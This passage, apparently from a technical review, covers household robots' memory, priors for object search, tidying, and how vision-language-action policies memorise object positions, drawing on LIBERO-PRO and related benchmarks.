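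Madani, Burns and colleagues (2026), in *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It*, studied the question in a simulation. Their agent lives on a grid of 15 by 15 squares, can see only the squares next to it and has to find food every day. Barriers fill 30% of the grid, and a tenth of them move each night. The agent also occasionally takes a wrong step without noticing, so its estimate of its position becomes less accurate during the day.

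With the most elaborate strategy, the agent stores what it saw on each square and when, and learns how reliable memories of different ages are. Since a tenth of the barriers move each night, a barrier seen yesterday is still there about 90% of the time. The agent uses these probabilities to draw up a likely map, plans a route and plans again when it meets an unexpected barrier. It needed an average of 80 steps to reach the food. An agent that only explored, preferring the squares it had visited least that day, needed 250. An agent that tried to repeat yesterday's movements and explored when they failed needed 209, so memorised movements were much less useful than a map.

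However, an agent that explored in the same way but could smell which direction the food was in needed only 99 steps, without any memory of earlier days. The map's advantage was modest in this setting. It grew in larger grids as long as the agent knew its position well. It shrank when the agent made more unnoticed wrong steps, and eventually simply following the smell worked better than using the map. The agent also had to keep updating its memory, and it could not maintain its performance when Madani and colleagues stopped the updates after the tenth day.

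In another test they moved the food between corners of the grid, either in a fixed order or at random, and varied how many days of memory the agent kept. The agent made no wrong steps in this test. It needed the following average numbers of steps:

| Memory kept | Two corners in turn | Two corners at random | Four corners in turn | Four corners at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 178 | 124 | 182 | 179 |
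| 2 days | 28 | 81 | 192 | 165 |
| 5 days | 35 | 59 | 33 | 159 |
| 10 days | 30 | 55 | 41 | 129 |

A simple agent that followed the smell and moved at random when it got stuck needed a little over 160 steps. When the food alternated between two corners, an agent with one day of memory did worse than the simple agent, because the food was never where it had been the day before. A second day of memory solved the problem. When the food rotated through four corners, two days were too few, because both remembered corners were wrong. A mug that alternates between the shelf and the dishwasher could mislead a household robot in the same way. Forgetting quickly helps after a sofa has moved for good, but it can be a mistake for objects that regularly return to the same few places.

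On the first day the agent had no memories, and it treated squares it had never seen as empty. A robot in an unfamiliar home can do better by predicting that the mugs are in the kitchen.

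## Searching for objects where they are usually kept

A robot's prior about where to find a mug can come from counts of which objects occur together, from a graph of how objects are related, or from a language model. The prior shortens the search if the home resembles the rooms, photographs or text it was built from. If the residents keep their things somewhere else, the robot looks in the wrong places first and takes longer than it would without the prior.

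### Counting objects that occur together

In *Visual Semantic Navigation Using Scene Priors*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2018) built a graph from more than 100,000 photographs in which people had labelled the objects and the relations between them. The graph has a node for each type of object and links two types if a relation between them occurred more than three times. If mugs are linked to coffee machines, a robot searching for a mug can use that link to choose to look in the cabinet next to a coffee machine it sees.

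The graph was one input to a neural network that learned to steer a simulated robot through reinforcement learning. In rooms where it had trained, the robot found familiar types of object in 56.7% of attempts. In new rooms it found them in 13.4%, compared with 10.4% for a similar network without the graph. The graph therefore offset only a small part of the drop in performance.

A link in this graph is either present or absent. Qian, Fu and Xiao (2023), in *Autonomous Search of Semantic Objects in Unknown Environments*, instead estimated how likely a room is to contain an object of type cᵢ if the robot has already seen one of type cⱼ there:

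p(cᵢ | cⱼ) = (N(cᵢ, cⱼ) + α) / (N(cⱼ) + α|C|)

N(cⱼ) is the number of times type cⱼ appeared in a room, N(cᵢ, cⱼ) is the number of times both types appeared in the same room, |C| is the number of object types, and α is a smoothing constant. Suppose there are 20 types and α is 0.5. If 40 rooms had a kettle and 30 of those also had a mug, the estimate for a mug near a kettle is 30.5/50 = 0.61. If 30 rooms had a bathtub and none had a mug, the estimate is 0.5/40 = 0.0125. Without smoothing it would be zero, and the robot would have no reason to look for a mug in a bathroom even after searching everywhere else. Smoothing also weakens real links, lowering the kettle estimate from 0.75 to 0.61.

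The robot uses these estimates to choose between frontiers, which are the edges between mapped floor and unseen space. Qian and colleagues multiply the probability that the target is in the room by the size of the frontier, because a longer edge can reveal more. A frontier of 20 map cells in the room with the kettle scores 0.61 × 20 = 12.2, and one of 60 cells in the room with the bathtub scores 0.75. But a frontier of 80 cells in a living room with a probability of 0.2 scores 16, so the robot may explore the living room before the room with the kettle. The planner also gives less weight to rewards that take longer to reach.

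In a simulated home with ten rooms, the robot found a towel in 96% of 25 runs when it had a prior about where objects are usually kept, and in 68% when Qian and colleagues removed the prior. Its average path was 5.0 metres with the prior and 8.7 metres without it. For television monitors, the success rates were 100% and 84%. These gains are large, but they come from a single home, so they provide little evidence about homes where the towels are in an odd place.

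### Asking a language model

Counting requires labelled rooms, whereas a language model has already learned from text that mentions kitchens and mugs. *LAMPP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-3 statements that a type of room has a particular object, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to "plausible" and "implausible". A simulated robot with a map of labelled rooms then visited the most plausible room first. It found its target in 66.5% of attempts, compared with 52.1% when it treated all rooms as equally likely. Relative to the original navigation software, the success rate rose by 33 percentage points for television monitors but did not rise for plants, which people put in almost any room.

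The robot also used the prior to decide whether it had found the object. Suppose its camera image is ten times more likely if there is a mug in view than if there isn't. That image raises the probability of a mug to 96% in a room with a prior of 0.7, but only to 34% in a room with a prior of 0.05. This prevents false alarms in ordinary homes, but it also means that a robot can drive past a mug in the bathroom because the prior for that room is low.

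*Room-Mediated Co-occurrence for Zero-Shot Object-Centric Semantic Navigation via Frontier Scoring* (Scicluna, Paul and Alempijevic, 2026) uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, to measure how similar an object's name is to the names of nine types of room. It converts the similarities into probabilities and scores two objects by how much their probabilities overlap. If a mug has probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for kitchen, office and bedroom, and a kettle has 0.9, 0.1 and 0, their score is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.65. The mug's score with a bed, which has 0, 0.1 and 0.9, is 0.11. For each object it recognises, the robot spreads that object's score with the target across the free floor, around walls and through doorways. It then heads for the frontier (an edge of the explored area) with the highest value.

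The robot reached its target in 53.9% of 2,000 simulated attempts. An earlier method, which compares the whole camera image with the target's name, succeeded in 52.3%. The gain may be small partly because the scores matched real co-occurrence only loosely, with a rank correlation of about 0.33. The targets were chairs, beds, potted plants, toilets, televisions and couches, so the test did not cover the small objects that people carry from room to room.

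### The cost of a wrong expectation

Suppose a flat has three rooms that each take two minutes to search, and the robot's prior for the mug is 0.7 for the kitchen, 0.2 for the living room and 0.1 for the bedroom. If the prior is right, searching in that order takes

0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.8 minutes

on average. Searching in random order takes 4 minutes, because the mug is equally likely to be in the first, second or third room the robot tries. If the true probabilities are reversed, so that the mug is in the bedroom 70% of the time, the robot's order takes 5.2 minutes. The prior saves 1.2 minutes in the ordinary home and wastes 1.2 in the reversed one, so it is worth using if more than half of homes are ordinary.

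The loss is limited because a prior only changes the search order, and the robot still gets to the bedroom eventually. The loss is greater if the robot gives up after a fixed time, since a search that would have succeeded late then fails.

When rooms take different times to search, and ignoring the time to drive between them, the robot should start with the room that has the highest probability of containing the object per minute of searching. If the kitchen has so many cupboards that searching it takes ten minutes, its rate is 0.07 per minute, compared with 0.1 for the living room. The robot should therefore search the living room first, even though the mug is probably in the kitchen.

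### A coffee mug in 18 places

In *SEEK*, Ginting, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the prior is wrong. They asked GPT-4 to estimate how likely each of 100 objects was to be in each of 27 types of room, then trained a small network on the answers so the robot did not need an internet connection. The robot combined these estimates with a scene graph, a layered record of the building's rooms and objects, which it built from a floor plan. Its planner chose the route with the shortest expected distance, taking into account where the robot would go next if the object was not in a room.

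They measured efficiency by success weighted by path length, or SPL:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

N is the number of runs, Sᵢ is 1 if run i succeeded and 0 otherwise, lᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the object, and pᵢ is the length of the path the robot took. A robot that drives 40 metres to a mug 10 metres away scores 0.25. In simulated homes, the robot scored 0.96 for fixed objects such as beds and sinks and 0.84 for movable ones such as clothes and towels. A robot that went to the nearest unvisited room each time scored 0.77 for fixed objects and 0.65 for movable ones.

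Ginting and colleagues then put a single coffee mug in a simulated office. They tried 18 placements, from the kitchen to a storage room for protective equipment, with three starting points. The nearest-room method averaged about 0.25. On average, the robot with the prior did worse than that when it had given the mug's room a probability below 0.5.

A threshold of 0.5 can make sense even in a building with many rooms, because an office can have mugs in several rooms and so these probabilities do not have to add up to one. A room with a probability of 0.4 can therefore be far down the list. The delay depends on how many likelier rooms the robot visits first and how far apart they are, so the threshold would be different in another building.

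The robot had given the storage room a probability of 0.05, but it found the mug there after 25 planning steps because each unsuccessful search lowers the probability of the room just searched and raises the others. In the three-room flat, suppose that a search of the kitchen would reveal the mug 90% of the time if it were there. After an unsuccessful search, the probability for the kitchen falls from 0.7 to 0.07/0.37 = 0.19. The living room rises to 0.54 and the bedroom to 0.27, so the robot should search another room next.

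The robot can also keep what it learns for later searches. In another test, Ginting and colleagues ran 12 searches for coffee mugs from three starting points and saved the updated probabilities after each search. The predictions became more accurate and the searches more efficient. Ginting and colleagues suggest that when the prior is poor, simply covering the rooms can work better until the robot has seen enough to correct the prior. By then the robot relies less on a prior about offices in general and more on its memory of one office, which can become outdated.

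### Homes arranged by habit

When an object in a home is kept in an unusual place, the reason is often someone's habit. For *User-Centric Object Navigation*, Wang, Zhu and Dong (2026) used GPT-4 to generate roughly 22,600 habits involving 489 types of object, such as keeping the coffee beans near the breakfast table. Before each attempt, they moved objects in a simulated home to fit 20 of the habits. The robot then had 300 steps to find one object.

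The best method used GPT-4 to choose which way to explore and had a perfect object detector. It succeeded in 25.1% of attempts without any information about the habits, in 27.8% when given a list of several hundred habits, and in 30.6% when a retrieval program first picked the most relevant ones. Two methods that turn camera images directly into movements succeeded in 2.1% and 1.0% of attempts.

Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores to a mismatch between common sense and the residents' habits. That is probably part of the explanation, but they report no control with the same objects in ordinary places. Comparing the scores with those on other tests can't isolate the effect either, because this test has many more types of object. The gain of 5.5 percentage points from giving the robot a list of the habits is better evidence of what a general prior misses. Even with the list, the robot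 failed in more than two thirds of attempts. One difficulty is that an object can have several habitual places, so the robot still has to search. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a current one might make better use of the list.

The habits are artificial. A panel of 26 people judged 98.5% of them feasible, but this does not show how common they are. In a trial in a real home-like space, a four-legged robot had to find a book. With the information that the resident liked to read before sleeping, it found the book at the foot of the bed. Without this information, the language model predicted that books were more likely to be in the living room than the kitchen, and the robot circled the living room several times without finding it.

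Habits matter less for some objects than for others, since nearly everyone keeps a toothbrush in the bathroom. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, asked 200 people to rate how fixed the places of 15 objects were, from 1 (random) to 5 (fixed). Their method mixes a prior for the population with one for the particular resident:

p = α · p_resident + (1 − α) · p_population

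The weight α is 0 for objects with an average rating of 4.3 or more, such as toothbrushes, and 1 for those rated 3.8 or below, such as chargers. For ratings in between, such as the mug's, α changes linearly, so a rating of 4.05 gives the two priors equal weight. In a blind comparison, people preferred the personalised predictions mainly for objects without a fixed place. However, the method predicts where a resident puts things from a personality questionnaire, using a model trained on simulated movements, whereas a robot that has been in the home for a month could learn this by observation.

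### Tidying a deliberate arrangement

A tidying robot uses the same kind of prior to decide which objects to move. If that prior is wrong, the robot puts somebody's belongings in the wrong place, whereas a wrong search prior only wastes a few minutes.

For *Housekeep* (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022), 372 people judged where objects belong in a tidy home. Ten people judged each combination of object and room, and a place counted as correct if more than half agreed. Agreement was low for fruit, medicines and packaged food. A simulated robot with access to all these judgements and a complete map put every object in a correct place by this rule. On average, though, only about 65% of the judges agreed with each placement, so a robot that followed the majority perfectly would still displease many owners.

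A more realistic version, which had to explore the home and rank places with a language model, left 30% of objects in a correct place and tidied the whole home in 1% of attempts. In some runs it misclassified correctly placed objects as misplaced and moved several of them before it found one that was actually misplaced.

In *TIDEE*, Sarch, Fang and colleagues (2022) trained a detector for out-of-place objects. They used a simulator's default rooms as tidy examples and made untidy ones by dropping or pushing objects at random. When the robot finds an out-of-place object, it predicts a suitable surface from its memory of the training rooms, searches for one and puts the object there. People preferred its choice to the most common place for that type of object 54% of the time, and to the simulator designers' original placement 34% of the time. In each comparison, 50% would mean that the two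 placements were equally good.

None of the training rooms had an object left in an odd place on purpose, so the detector could not learn to tell an unusual arrangement from a mess. A wheelchair user may keep plates on a low table, and somebody may leave pills by the kettle as a reminder to take them in the morning. A robot with such a detector might put the plates and pills in a cupboard, and do it again the next day after the owner has put them back.

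Even a fairly accurate detector of misplaced objects would cause a robot to move many things by mistake, because most things in a home are where somebody wants them. Suppose 5 of 100 objects are misplaced, and the detector flags 90% of these and 5% of the rest. On average, the robot then moves 4.5 misplaced objects and 4.75 that it should leave alone.

An owner can correct the robot's prior about where objects belong. Sarch and colleagues tried this with alarm clocks, which are often on desks in the simulator. They gave the detector the sentence "alarm clock is supported by desk" as an example of something out of place and trained it a little further. In three test rooms, its estimated probability that the clock on the desk was out of place rose from about 0.1 to between 0.62 and 0.76. An owner could use the same method to mark an unusual place as correct, but would have to think of the instruction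 first, and the instruction would apply to every alarm clock in the home.

The robot could also restore a recorded arrangement, which doesn't require knowing where objects such as clocks belong. In another test, a simplified version of the robot looked around a room and then had to put everything back after the objects were shuffled. It restored the room completely in 2.4% of attempts, which was better than the previous best method but far from useful. Even a robot that did this perfectly would undo any changes the owner had made since the recording.

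More recent work gives robots a record of the household's preferences. In the tidying task of *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a household memory specifies where belongings go, and the robot should not disturb objects that are already in the right place. *EgoAsk* (2026) lists other things a robot may need to learn from its owners, including who owns an object, what it means to them and how they use it in their daily routine. This information would help in a shared home, where the robot needs to know whose preference applies to which mug.

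If the robot has no such record, it can ask. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) instructs its household agent to search its memory for personal preferences, and to ask the user if a request is ambiguous or contains a word such as "favorite". But a robot may find a request to tidy the kitchen clear and move the pills without asking. It would be safer for the robot to ask before moving any object it finds in an unexpected place. With the detector in the example above, that would mean about nine questions for 100 objects, about half of them concerning things the owner wants left alone. If the robot remembers the answers, it should ask fewer questions the next day.

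## How robot arms come to memorise object positions

Even after a robot has found a mug, its policy for picking it up may have memorised a pattern in the layout that nobody intended it to learn, such as the mug always standing to the left of the sink. People usually notice that a position has been memorised only when somebody moves the object.

### What the training loss rewards

In a simple version of behaviour cloning, a program adjusts the network's weights θ to minimise the mean squared error:

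L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ‖π_θ(sᵢ, ℓᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

N is the number of recorded moments. At moment i, sᵢ is what the robot sensed, ℓᵢ is the instruction, aᵢ is the demonstrator's action and π_θ(sᵢ, ℓᵢ) is the policy's action. The loss depends only on how close the two actions are, so a policy can get a low loss without using the camera if it can predict the action some other way.

Suppose the mug stood to the left of the sink in all fifty demonstrations, and its position along the counter varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. A policy that locates the mug perfectly has a mean squared error of 0, while one that ignores the image and always reaches to the average position has an error of 0.5² = 0.25 cm². If the demonstrators' own reaches varied around the mug with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the errors rise to 1 and 1.25 cm². With a gripper that can be 2 cm off and still grasp the mug, both policies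 succeed in practically every test with the mug in its usual place. If somebody moves the mug 20 cm, the second policy misses by 20 cm, a squared error of 400 cm². Training never penalised this failure because no demonstration included such a move.

The policy that locates the mug still has the lower loss, by 0.25 square centimetres. Whether the network learns that policy depends on how hard it is to learn to locate a mug to within half a centimetre. It may instead learn to send the arm to the usual place and then correct for the small offset it sees on arrival. This removes most of the remaining error but still fails if the mug is far away. If one of the fifty demonstrations had the mug 20 cm to the right, always reaching to the average point would give a loss of about 8 square centimetres, over thirty times as much as before, so training would favour locating the mug much more strongly.

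Many current VLA models use a more elaborate loss. π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, for example, use flow matching, in which the network learns to move random numbers step by step towards the demonstrated action chunk. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows that this loss also permits memorising. The best prediction is an average over the demonstrated actions that fit the image and the instruction. If the instruction alone nearly determines the demonstrated movement, leaving out the image hardly changes that average.

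Memorising an object's position is a form of shortcut learning, like relying on the camera viewpoint in Xing and colleagues' experiment. According to *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), the correlation behind a shortcut is easier to learn than the intended rule. For example, "left of the sink" is easier to learn than "wherever the mug is".

### How small errors compound

The loss treats each recorded moment separately, but in a rollout every action affects what the robot sees next. If the gripper drifts 1 cm to the side, the next image differs slightly from any in the demonstrations, so the next action is likely to be a little worse.

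Suppose a task takes 100 decisions and the policy makes a mistake in 0.1% of them. If it always recovers immediately, an average rollout contains 0.1 bad decisions. If it can't recover, because no demonstration covers the situation it is now in, every decision after the first mistake is also bad, and the average rises to about 5. For a task with 200 decisions, the average is about 19. In this worst case, the number of bad decisions grows roughly with the square of the task's length, as long as mistakes are rare.

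Action chunks reduce the number of decisions, but the robot then acts for longer on an old image. Moving the mug makes the problem worse because even the first image differs from the demonstrations. A good policy would then need to recover from a change that its own actions did not cause.

### LIBERO-PRO

LIBERO has 130 simulated tasks, each with fifty human demonstrations. Researchers mostly report results on four suites of ten tasks each. In Spatial, the robot picks up a bowl from a specified place. In Object, it puts a specified grocery item into a basket. Goal has ten different goals in one scene, and Long has tasks with several steps. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counted 79 papers with LIBERO results in March 2026 alone.

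For LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues changed the tasks in five ways. They altered the colour, texture or size of objects, moved objects, reworded the instruction, asked for a different task or replaced the surroundings. They tested three VLA models that developers had already trained on LIBERO: OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5. Each model made 50 attempts at each task, so every percentage for a suite rests on 500 rollouts. In the position test, a task object trades places with another object. These are the success rates:

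| Suite | OpenVLA: standard / moved | π0: standard / moved | π0.5: standard / moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 98% / 0% | 92% / 0% | 97% / 38% |
| Spatial | 98% / 0% | 97% / 0% | 98% / 20% |
| Object | 99% / 0% | 98% / 0% | 98% / 17% |
| Long | 93% / 0% | 82% / 0% | 93% / 8% |

The 0% success rate given for π0 on the Object suite should be 2%, because π0 succeeded in 10% of rollouts on two of the ten tasks.

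The models did much better when only the wording of the instruction or the look of an object changed, mostly staying within a few points of their standard scores. This is weak evidence of understanding, because the demonstrated movement still works after such a change. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) notes that OpenVLA averages 52% over all of LIBERO-PRO, even though it solved none of the tests with moved objects or new tasks.

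The scores for new tasks were also near zero, but they are less reliable because the benchmark's software took the instruction from the file name, which still described the old task, while the simulator scored the new one. When Chen and colleagues gave π0.5 the right instruction, it succeeded in 11% to 53% of rollouts, depending on the suite. This problem doesn't affect the position test, because its instruction doesn't change.

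The 38% for π0.5 on the Goal suite is the best score in the position test, but its results varied widely between tasks. In the Goal suite, it never turned on the stove after the change. In the Spatial suite, it succeeded in 98% of rollouts when it had to take the bowl from a ramekin and in 90% when the bowl was on a cabinet, but it failed every rollout in five of the ten tasks. In the Object suite, it moved the barbecue sauce every time, the butter 54% of the time and the ketchup 20% of the time, but never moved the other seven items. The owner of such a robot would find that it can always fetch one item and never another, rather than fetching every item one time in five.

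Some of these successes may also be luck. After a swap, an object can end up where another training task's target used to stand. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this in two of the five tasks it examines closely. An arm that goes to a familiar place may then find the right object there.

### How far an object has to move

A swap has no fixed distance, so it can't show where the failures begin. LIBERO-PRO also includes versions of the Object suite that shift the target along one axis of the table. Zhou and colleagues reported that OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero beyond 0.2 "units" and π0.5 beyond 0.4. Singh and Kanjilal worked out from the files that 0.1 units is 7 cm, and ran π0.5 for 200 rollouts at each distance:

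| Target shifted by | Along the first axis | Along the second axis |
|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 91% | 92% |
| 14 cm | 60% | 61% |
| 21 cm | 40% | 19% |
| 28 cm | 11% | 7% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 0% |

Without a shift, π0.5 succeeded in all 200 rollouts. At 35 cm, half of the rollouts were impossible for any robot, mostly because the target was out of reach or the files had moved the basket off the table. π0.5 also failed in the possible ones. The gradual decline suggests that the policy can correct for a small offset. The average move in the HD-EPIC recordings of real kitchens was much longer than the distances in the table.

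### Later models on the same test

A newer or larger model does not necessarily do better when objects trade places. The first three rows below come from the benchmark's leaderboard, and the results for the last two systems come from their developers' own tests.

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| NORA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
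| GR00T-N1.7, run by Chen and colleagues | 1% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| π0.5, run by Chen and colleagues | 47% | 18% | 34% | 9% |
| π0.5 retrained with additional layouts | 74% | 71% | 56% | 35% |
| RageVLA, small version | 53% | 94% | 36% | 51% |

π0.5 scores 47% on the Spatial suite here, but 20% in Zhou and colleagues' table. Zhang and colleagues got 45%, so the 20% figure may be wrong, but nobody has explained the difference. They also got 14% for π0 on the Goal suite, where the original score was zero.

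RageVLA has 0.21 billion parameters, compared with 3.3 billion for π0.5. Singh and Kanjilal trained it on more than 130,000 simulated demonstrations with randomly placed objects and furniture, and gave the policy a list of objects with their positions. To test whether the policy used the list, they gave each object in it the position of another and left the camera images unchanged. Success in the original layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, whereas a policy that only replayed a movement would have been unaffected. However, all of this was in simulation, and the system detects only the kinds of object that occur in LIBERO.

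Singh and Kanjilal also discuss ASPIRE, in which a large language model writes and debugs a separate program for each task. Its reported success on the position test is high, but writing each program takes about an hour and costs $12 to $18 with the most successful models. People can read these programs, as they could read Polly's code.

### Where the arm goes instead

Zhou and colleagues examined what a robot arm does when it fails, which a success rate doesn't show. They instructed the arm to pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket. When they put alphabet soup where the dressing had been, the arm made nearly the same movement and picked up the soup. When they left the spot empty, it closed its gripper on air. Replacing the instruction with "xxx" made no visible difference either. These are single cases described without counts, but they agree with what other researchers have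 since measured.

Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Is OpenVLA Truly Robust?*, placed the target at ten positions, six from the Object suite and four new ones. They ran ten trials for each task and position, first with the other objects on the table and then without them. OpenVLA succeeded only at the two positions they identify as the ones used in training, and never in more than half of the trials. It failed even at a new position about 7 cm from a trained one. At the start of each rollout, the arm moved toward one of the two trained positions, apparently at random, regardless of where the target was. A random choice between two positions is right half the time, which explains why OpenVLA did not succeed more often.

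With two possible mug positions, the policy in the worked example would minimise squared error without using visual input by sending the gripper to the empty spot halfway between them. OpenVLA instead chooses its actions from a fixed set of options and learns a probability for each, so it can move to each position half the time.

The 50% ceiling is hard to reconcile with OpenVLA's standard score of 99% on the same suite. Pang and colleagues had switched off LIBERO's saved starting states, which shift the objects, the basket and the arm very slightly. The policy may have relied on these tiny differences to choose between the two places, or the new start may have disturbed it in some other way. They tested neither explanation.

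Chen and colleagues watched 381 rollouts of π0.5 after changes to the scene or the instruction. In 69% of them, the robot performed a task it had practised, usually the original one. In 27%, it did what the changed situation required, or nearly so, and in only 4% did it move without any recognisable purpose. Most failures therefore looked competent, and an owner watching might not notice the mistake until the robot brought the wrong object.

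They also found that π0.5 does not just replay stored coordinates. When they shifted the target by 10 cm, the arm followed it in 25 of 30 rollouts. When they swapped the target with another object, the arm usually went to the old place and took whatever was there. When they put the wrong object 10 cm from the old place, the arm went to it in all nine rollouts. The policy has therefore memorised something closer to "take the thing that is about here" than to a fixed path, like the compromise in the worked example.

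### Seeing the moved object and reaching elsewhere

Zhang and colleagues tested what determines where the arm goes. They recorded where the gripper first closed for six VLA models on five tasks from the Object suite. After a swap moved the target, five of the models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the target's old position, while π0.5 reached the moved target in 42 of 200 rollouts. The policy may recognise the scene and repeat the task associated with it, or it may link the object's name to a position. To distinguish between these explanations, they left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object.

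Three models, including a later version of OpenVLA, still sent the arm to the original task's location, which Zhang and colleagues call a scene shortcut. π0, its variant π0-FAST and, usually, π0.5 instead sent the arm to where the newly requested object had stood in its own training scenes, which they call an instruction shortcut. A home robot with an instruction shortcut, when asked for the milk, would reach for where the milk used to be, even in a rearranged kitchen.

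They then examined the networks' attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input draws on the others. In π0.5, but not in π0, the words for an object attended strongly to that object's part of the image, even after the object had moved. So π0.5 could apparently locate the object, but its arm mostly went somewhere else.

The instruction can influence π0.5's actions through two routes. In the first, the image part of the network reads the instruction, which marks the named object, and the action part then reads the image. In the second, the action part reads the instruction directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked one route at a time. Under a stricter count, which excluded places where other targets had stood in training, the unmodified policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 rollouts. That number fell to 0 when they blocked the route through the image and rose to 64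 when they blocked the direct route. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 rollouts.

The two routes produce the same result when the object is in its usual place and different results once it has moved. As in the worked example, the demonstrations don't favour either route. Strengthening the first route and suppressing the second, without retraining, raised success on the Object suite's position test from 16.6% to 40.8%, but lowered it on the standard test by 1.5 percentage points. The change didn't help with every object. For the barbecue sauce, the attention did not pick out the right bottle, so there was little to strengthen.

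In another test, Zhang and colleagues moved three objects, left their old places empty, and again found that success depended on how far the target had moved. π0.5 reached every target that had moved less than 20 cm, but only 24% of those that had moved more than 30 cm. π0 reached 42.5% of the targets that had moved least, and none that had moved more than 20 cm. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the actions depend mainly on the image near the gripper, so the policy can refine a reach that is nearly right but cannot redirect one that started towards the wrong side of the table.

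A model can also reach the right object and still fail the task. On the Spatial suite's position test, a model called SmolVLA first closed its gripper on the right object in 89% of rollouts but completed none of them.

### Coins and houses

Agents other than robot arms can also memorise positions, even when they aren't trained by behaviour cloning. Langosco, Koch and colleagues described an earlier case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where they used reinforcement learning to train agents in CoinRun, a video game in which a character earns a reward for getting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end, still jumping over obstacles competently.

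This kind of failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, is called goal misgeneralisation. "Get the coin" and "get to the end of the level" had earned the same reward throughout training, just as "take the milk" and "take the thing over there" fit the same demonstrations. An arm that smoothly picks up the wrong object is failing in a similar way. Knocking things over is a different problem and may be easier to notice.

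In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) trained simulated robots using eight kinds of agent and five houses. Each was trained in a single house to find an object, such as a bed, that was always in the same place. The tests kept the layout and changed only how things looked. On average, agents that had learned their house succeeded in 94% of attempts there, and in 66% after new materials covered the walls, floors and ceilings. Adding small objects made no difference.

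The agents may have memorised where the bed was and used the wallpaper to work out where they were. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that this may be part of the explanation, but they never moved the bed, so it is unclear how much the agents relied on its position. However, an agent trained with a standard reinforcement learning method, without earlier training on images, fell from 94% to 58% when only the look of the target changed. An agent that only drove to a memorised spot should have lost much less. This one seems to have memorised the appearance of one particular bed or fridge, which would cause trouble when the owner buys a new one.

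### Do the tests measure the models or their data?

A reasonable objection to LIBERO-PRO is that it tests models trained on fifty near-identical demonstrations of each task. Almost any learner could pick up a shortcut from such data, so the zero scores may be weak evidence of what VLA models can do. Jiang and colleagues make the related point that LIBERO-PRO moves objects to places outside the training data, so a drop in performance may reflect weak generalisation rather than models tuned too closely to the benchmark.

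They also built a model with 0.09 billion parameters that cannot read instructions and only looks up the task number. On the Spatial, Object, Goal and Long suites of LIBERO, the standard test, it scored 99.0%, 100.0%, 98.8% and 92.4%, within one percentage point of the best published result on the first three. A high LIBERO score is therefore no evidence that a policy understands its instructions, though a policy that does understand them would also score highly.

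OpenVLA was better at picking out objects in the different simulator used in *Nouns, Not Modifiers*, where it was 90% accurate when the instruction named a specific object. A model that could only move its arm to two fixed points would be unlikely to do that well, which suggests that the version trained on LIBERO's Object suite had learned, or relearned, to ignore where things are. But OpenVLA also had defaults in the other simulator, where it was 80% accurate when the instruction said "right" and 15% when it said "left".

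The strongest support for the objection comes from an experiment with a real robot arm. Chen and colleagues recorded 400 demonstrations in a single layout and another 400 across four layouts, in which the same instruction required different reaches. When objects were at positions that neither set contained, the policy trained on one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials and the policy trained on four succeeded in 30. A third policy, whose training also presented matching demonstrations from different layouts together, succeeded in 35. In the original layout, the one-layout policy succeeded in all 40 trials and the other two in 37 each. All three policies were trained on the same number of demonstrations, so the variety of positions must account for most of the gain.

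Collecting more demonstrations of the same layouts did not help. In simulation, increasing the training data from a quarter of the original LIBERO demonstrations to all of them still left success on moved objects and new tasks at least 34 percentage points below the standard score. Adding layouts can even reduce success if the robot can't tell them apart. In one early attempt, Chen and colleagues mirrored the scenes of the Object suite from front to back, which changed the required movement but left the most prominent objects in similar parts of the image. Success in the original scenes fell from 94% to 24%.

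What a model learned before its final training also affects how badly narrow data harm it. Zhang and colleagues compared π0 and π0.5 before either had seen LIBERO and found that π0 had already lost the ability to attend to a moved object. Both models then trained on the same demonstrations, and only π0.5 could still attend to a moved object afterwards.

Robot arms can also fail at positions that the training data do cover. Jiang and colleagues tested this on CALVIN, a benchmark in which a simulated arm carries out five tasks in a row. The blocks start at varying positions during training but always at the same ones in the official test. When the team drew new starting positions from the training range, a policy called X-VLA completed 3.14 tasks on average, compared with 4.17 in the official test. The other two policies they tried also did worse.

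LIBERO-PRO is thus a poor guide to the best a VLA model could do with varied data, so broader tests such as *LIBERO-Plus* are also worth looking at. It better reflects what happens when somebody teaches a robot one task in one place. An owner who records fifty demonstrations in their own kitchen, returning the mug to the same spot each time, will produce much the same kind of data as LIBERO.

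## How far performance falls when the scene changes

In LIBERO-PRO, many policies failed completely when two objects swapped positions. In a home, someone may also close the curtains, the robot may stop a little farther from the counter, or a child may take the mug while the arm is reaching for it. Several later tests compare how much different changes reduce performance, and some also vary the size or timing of a single change.

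### Seven kinds of change

*LIBERO-Plus* uses the same four suites of simulated tasks as LIBERO and changes one aspect of them at a time. Its developers tested ten models, most of which had standard scores above 85%. The table gives success rates for π0 and for OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, and the average loss over all ten models:

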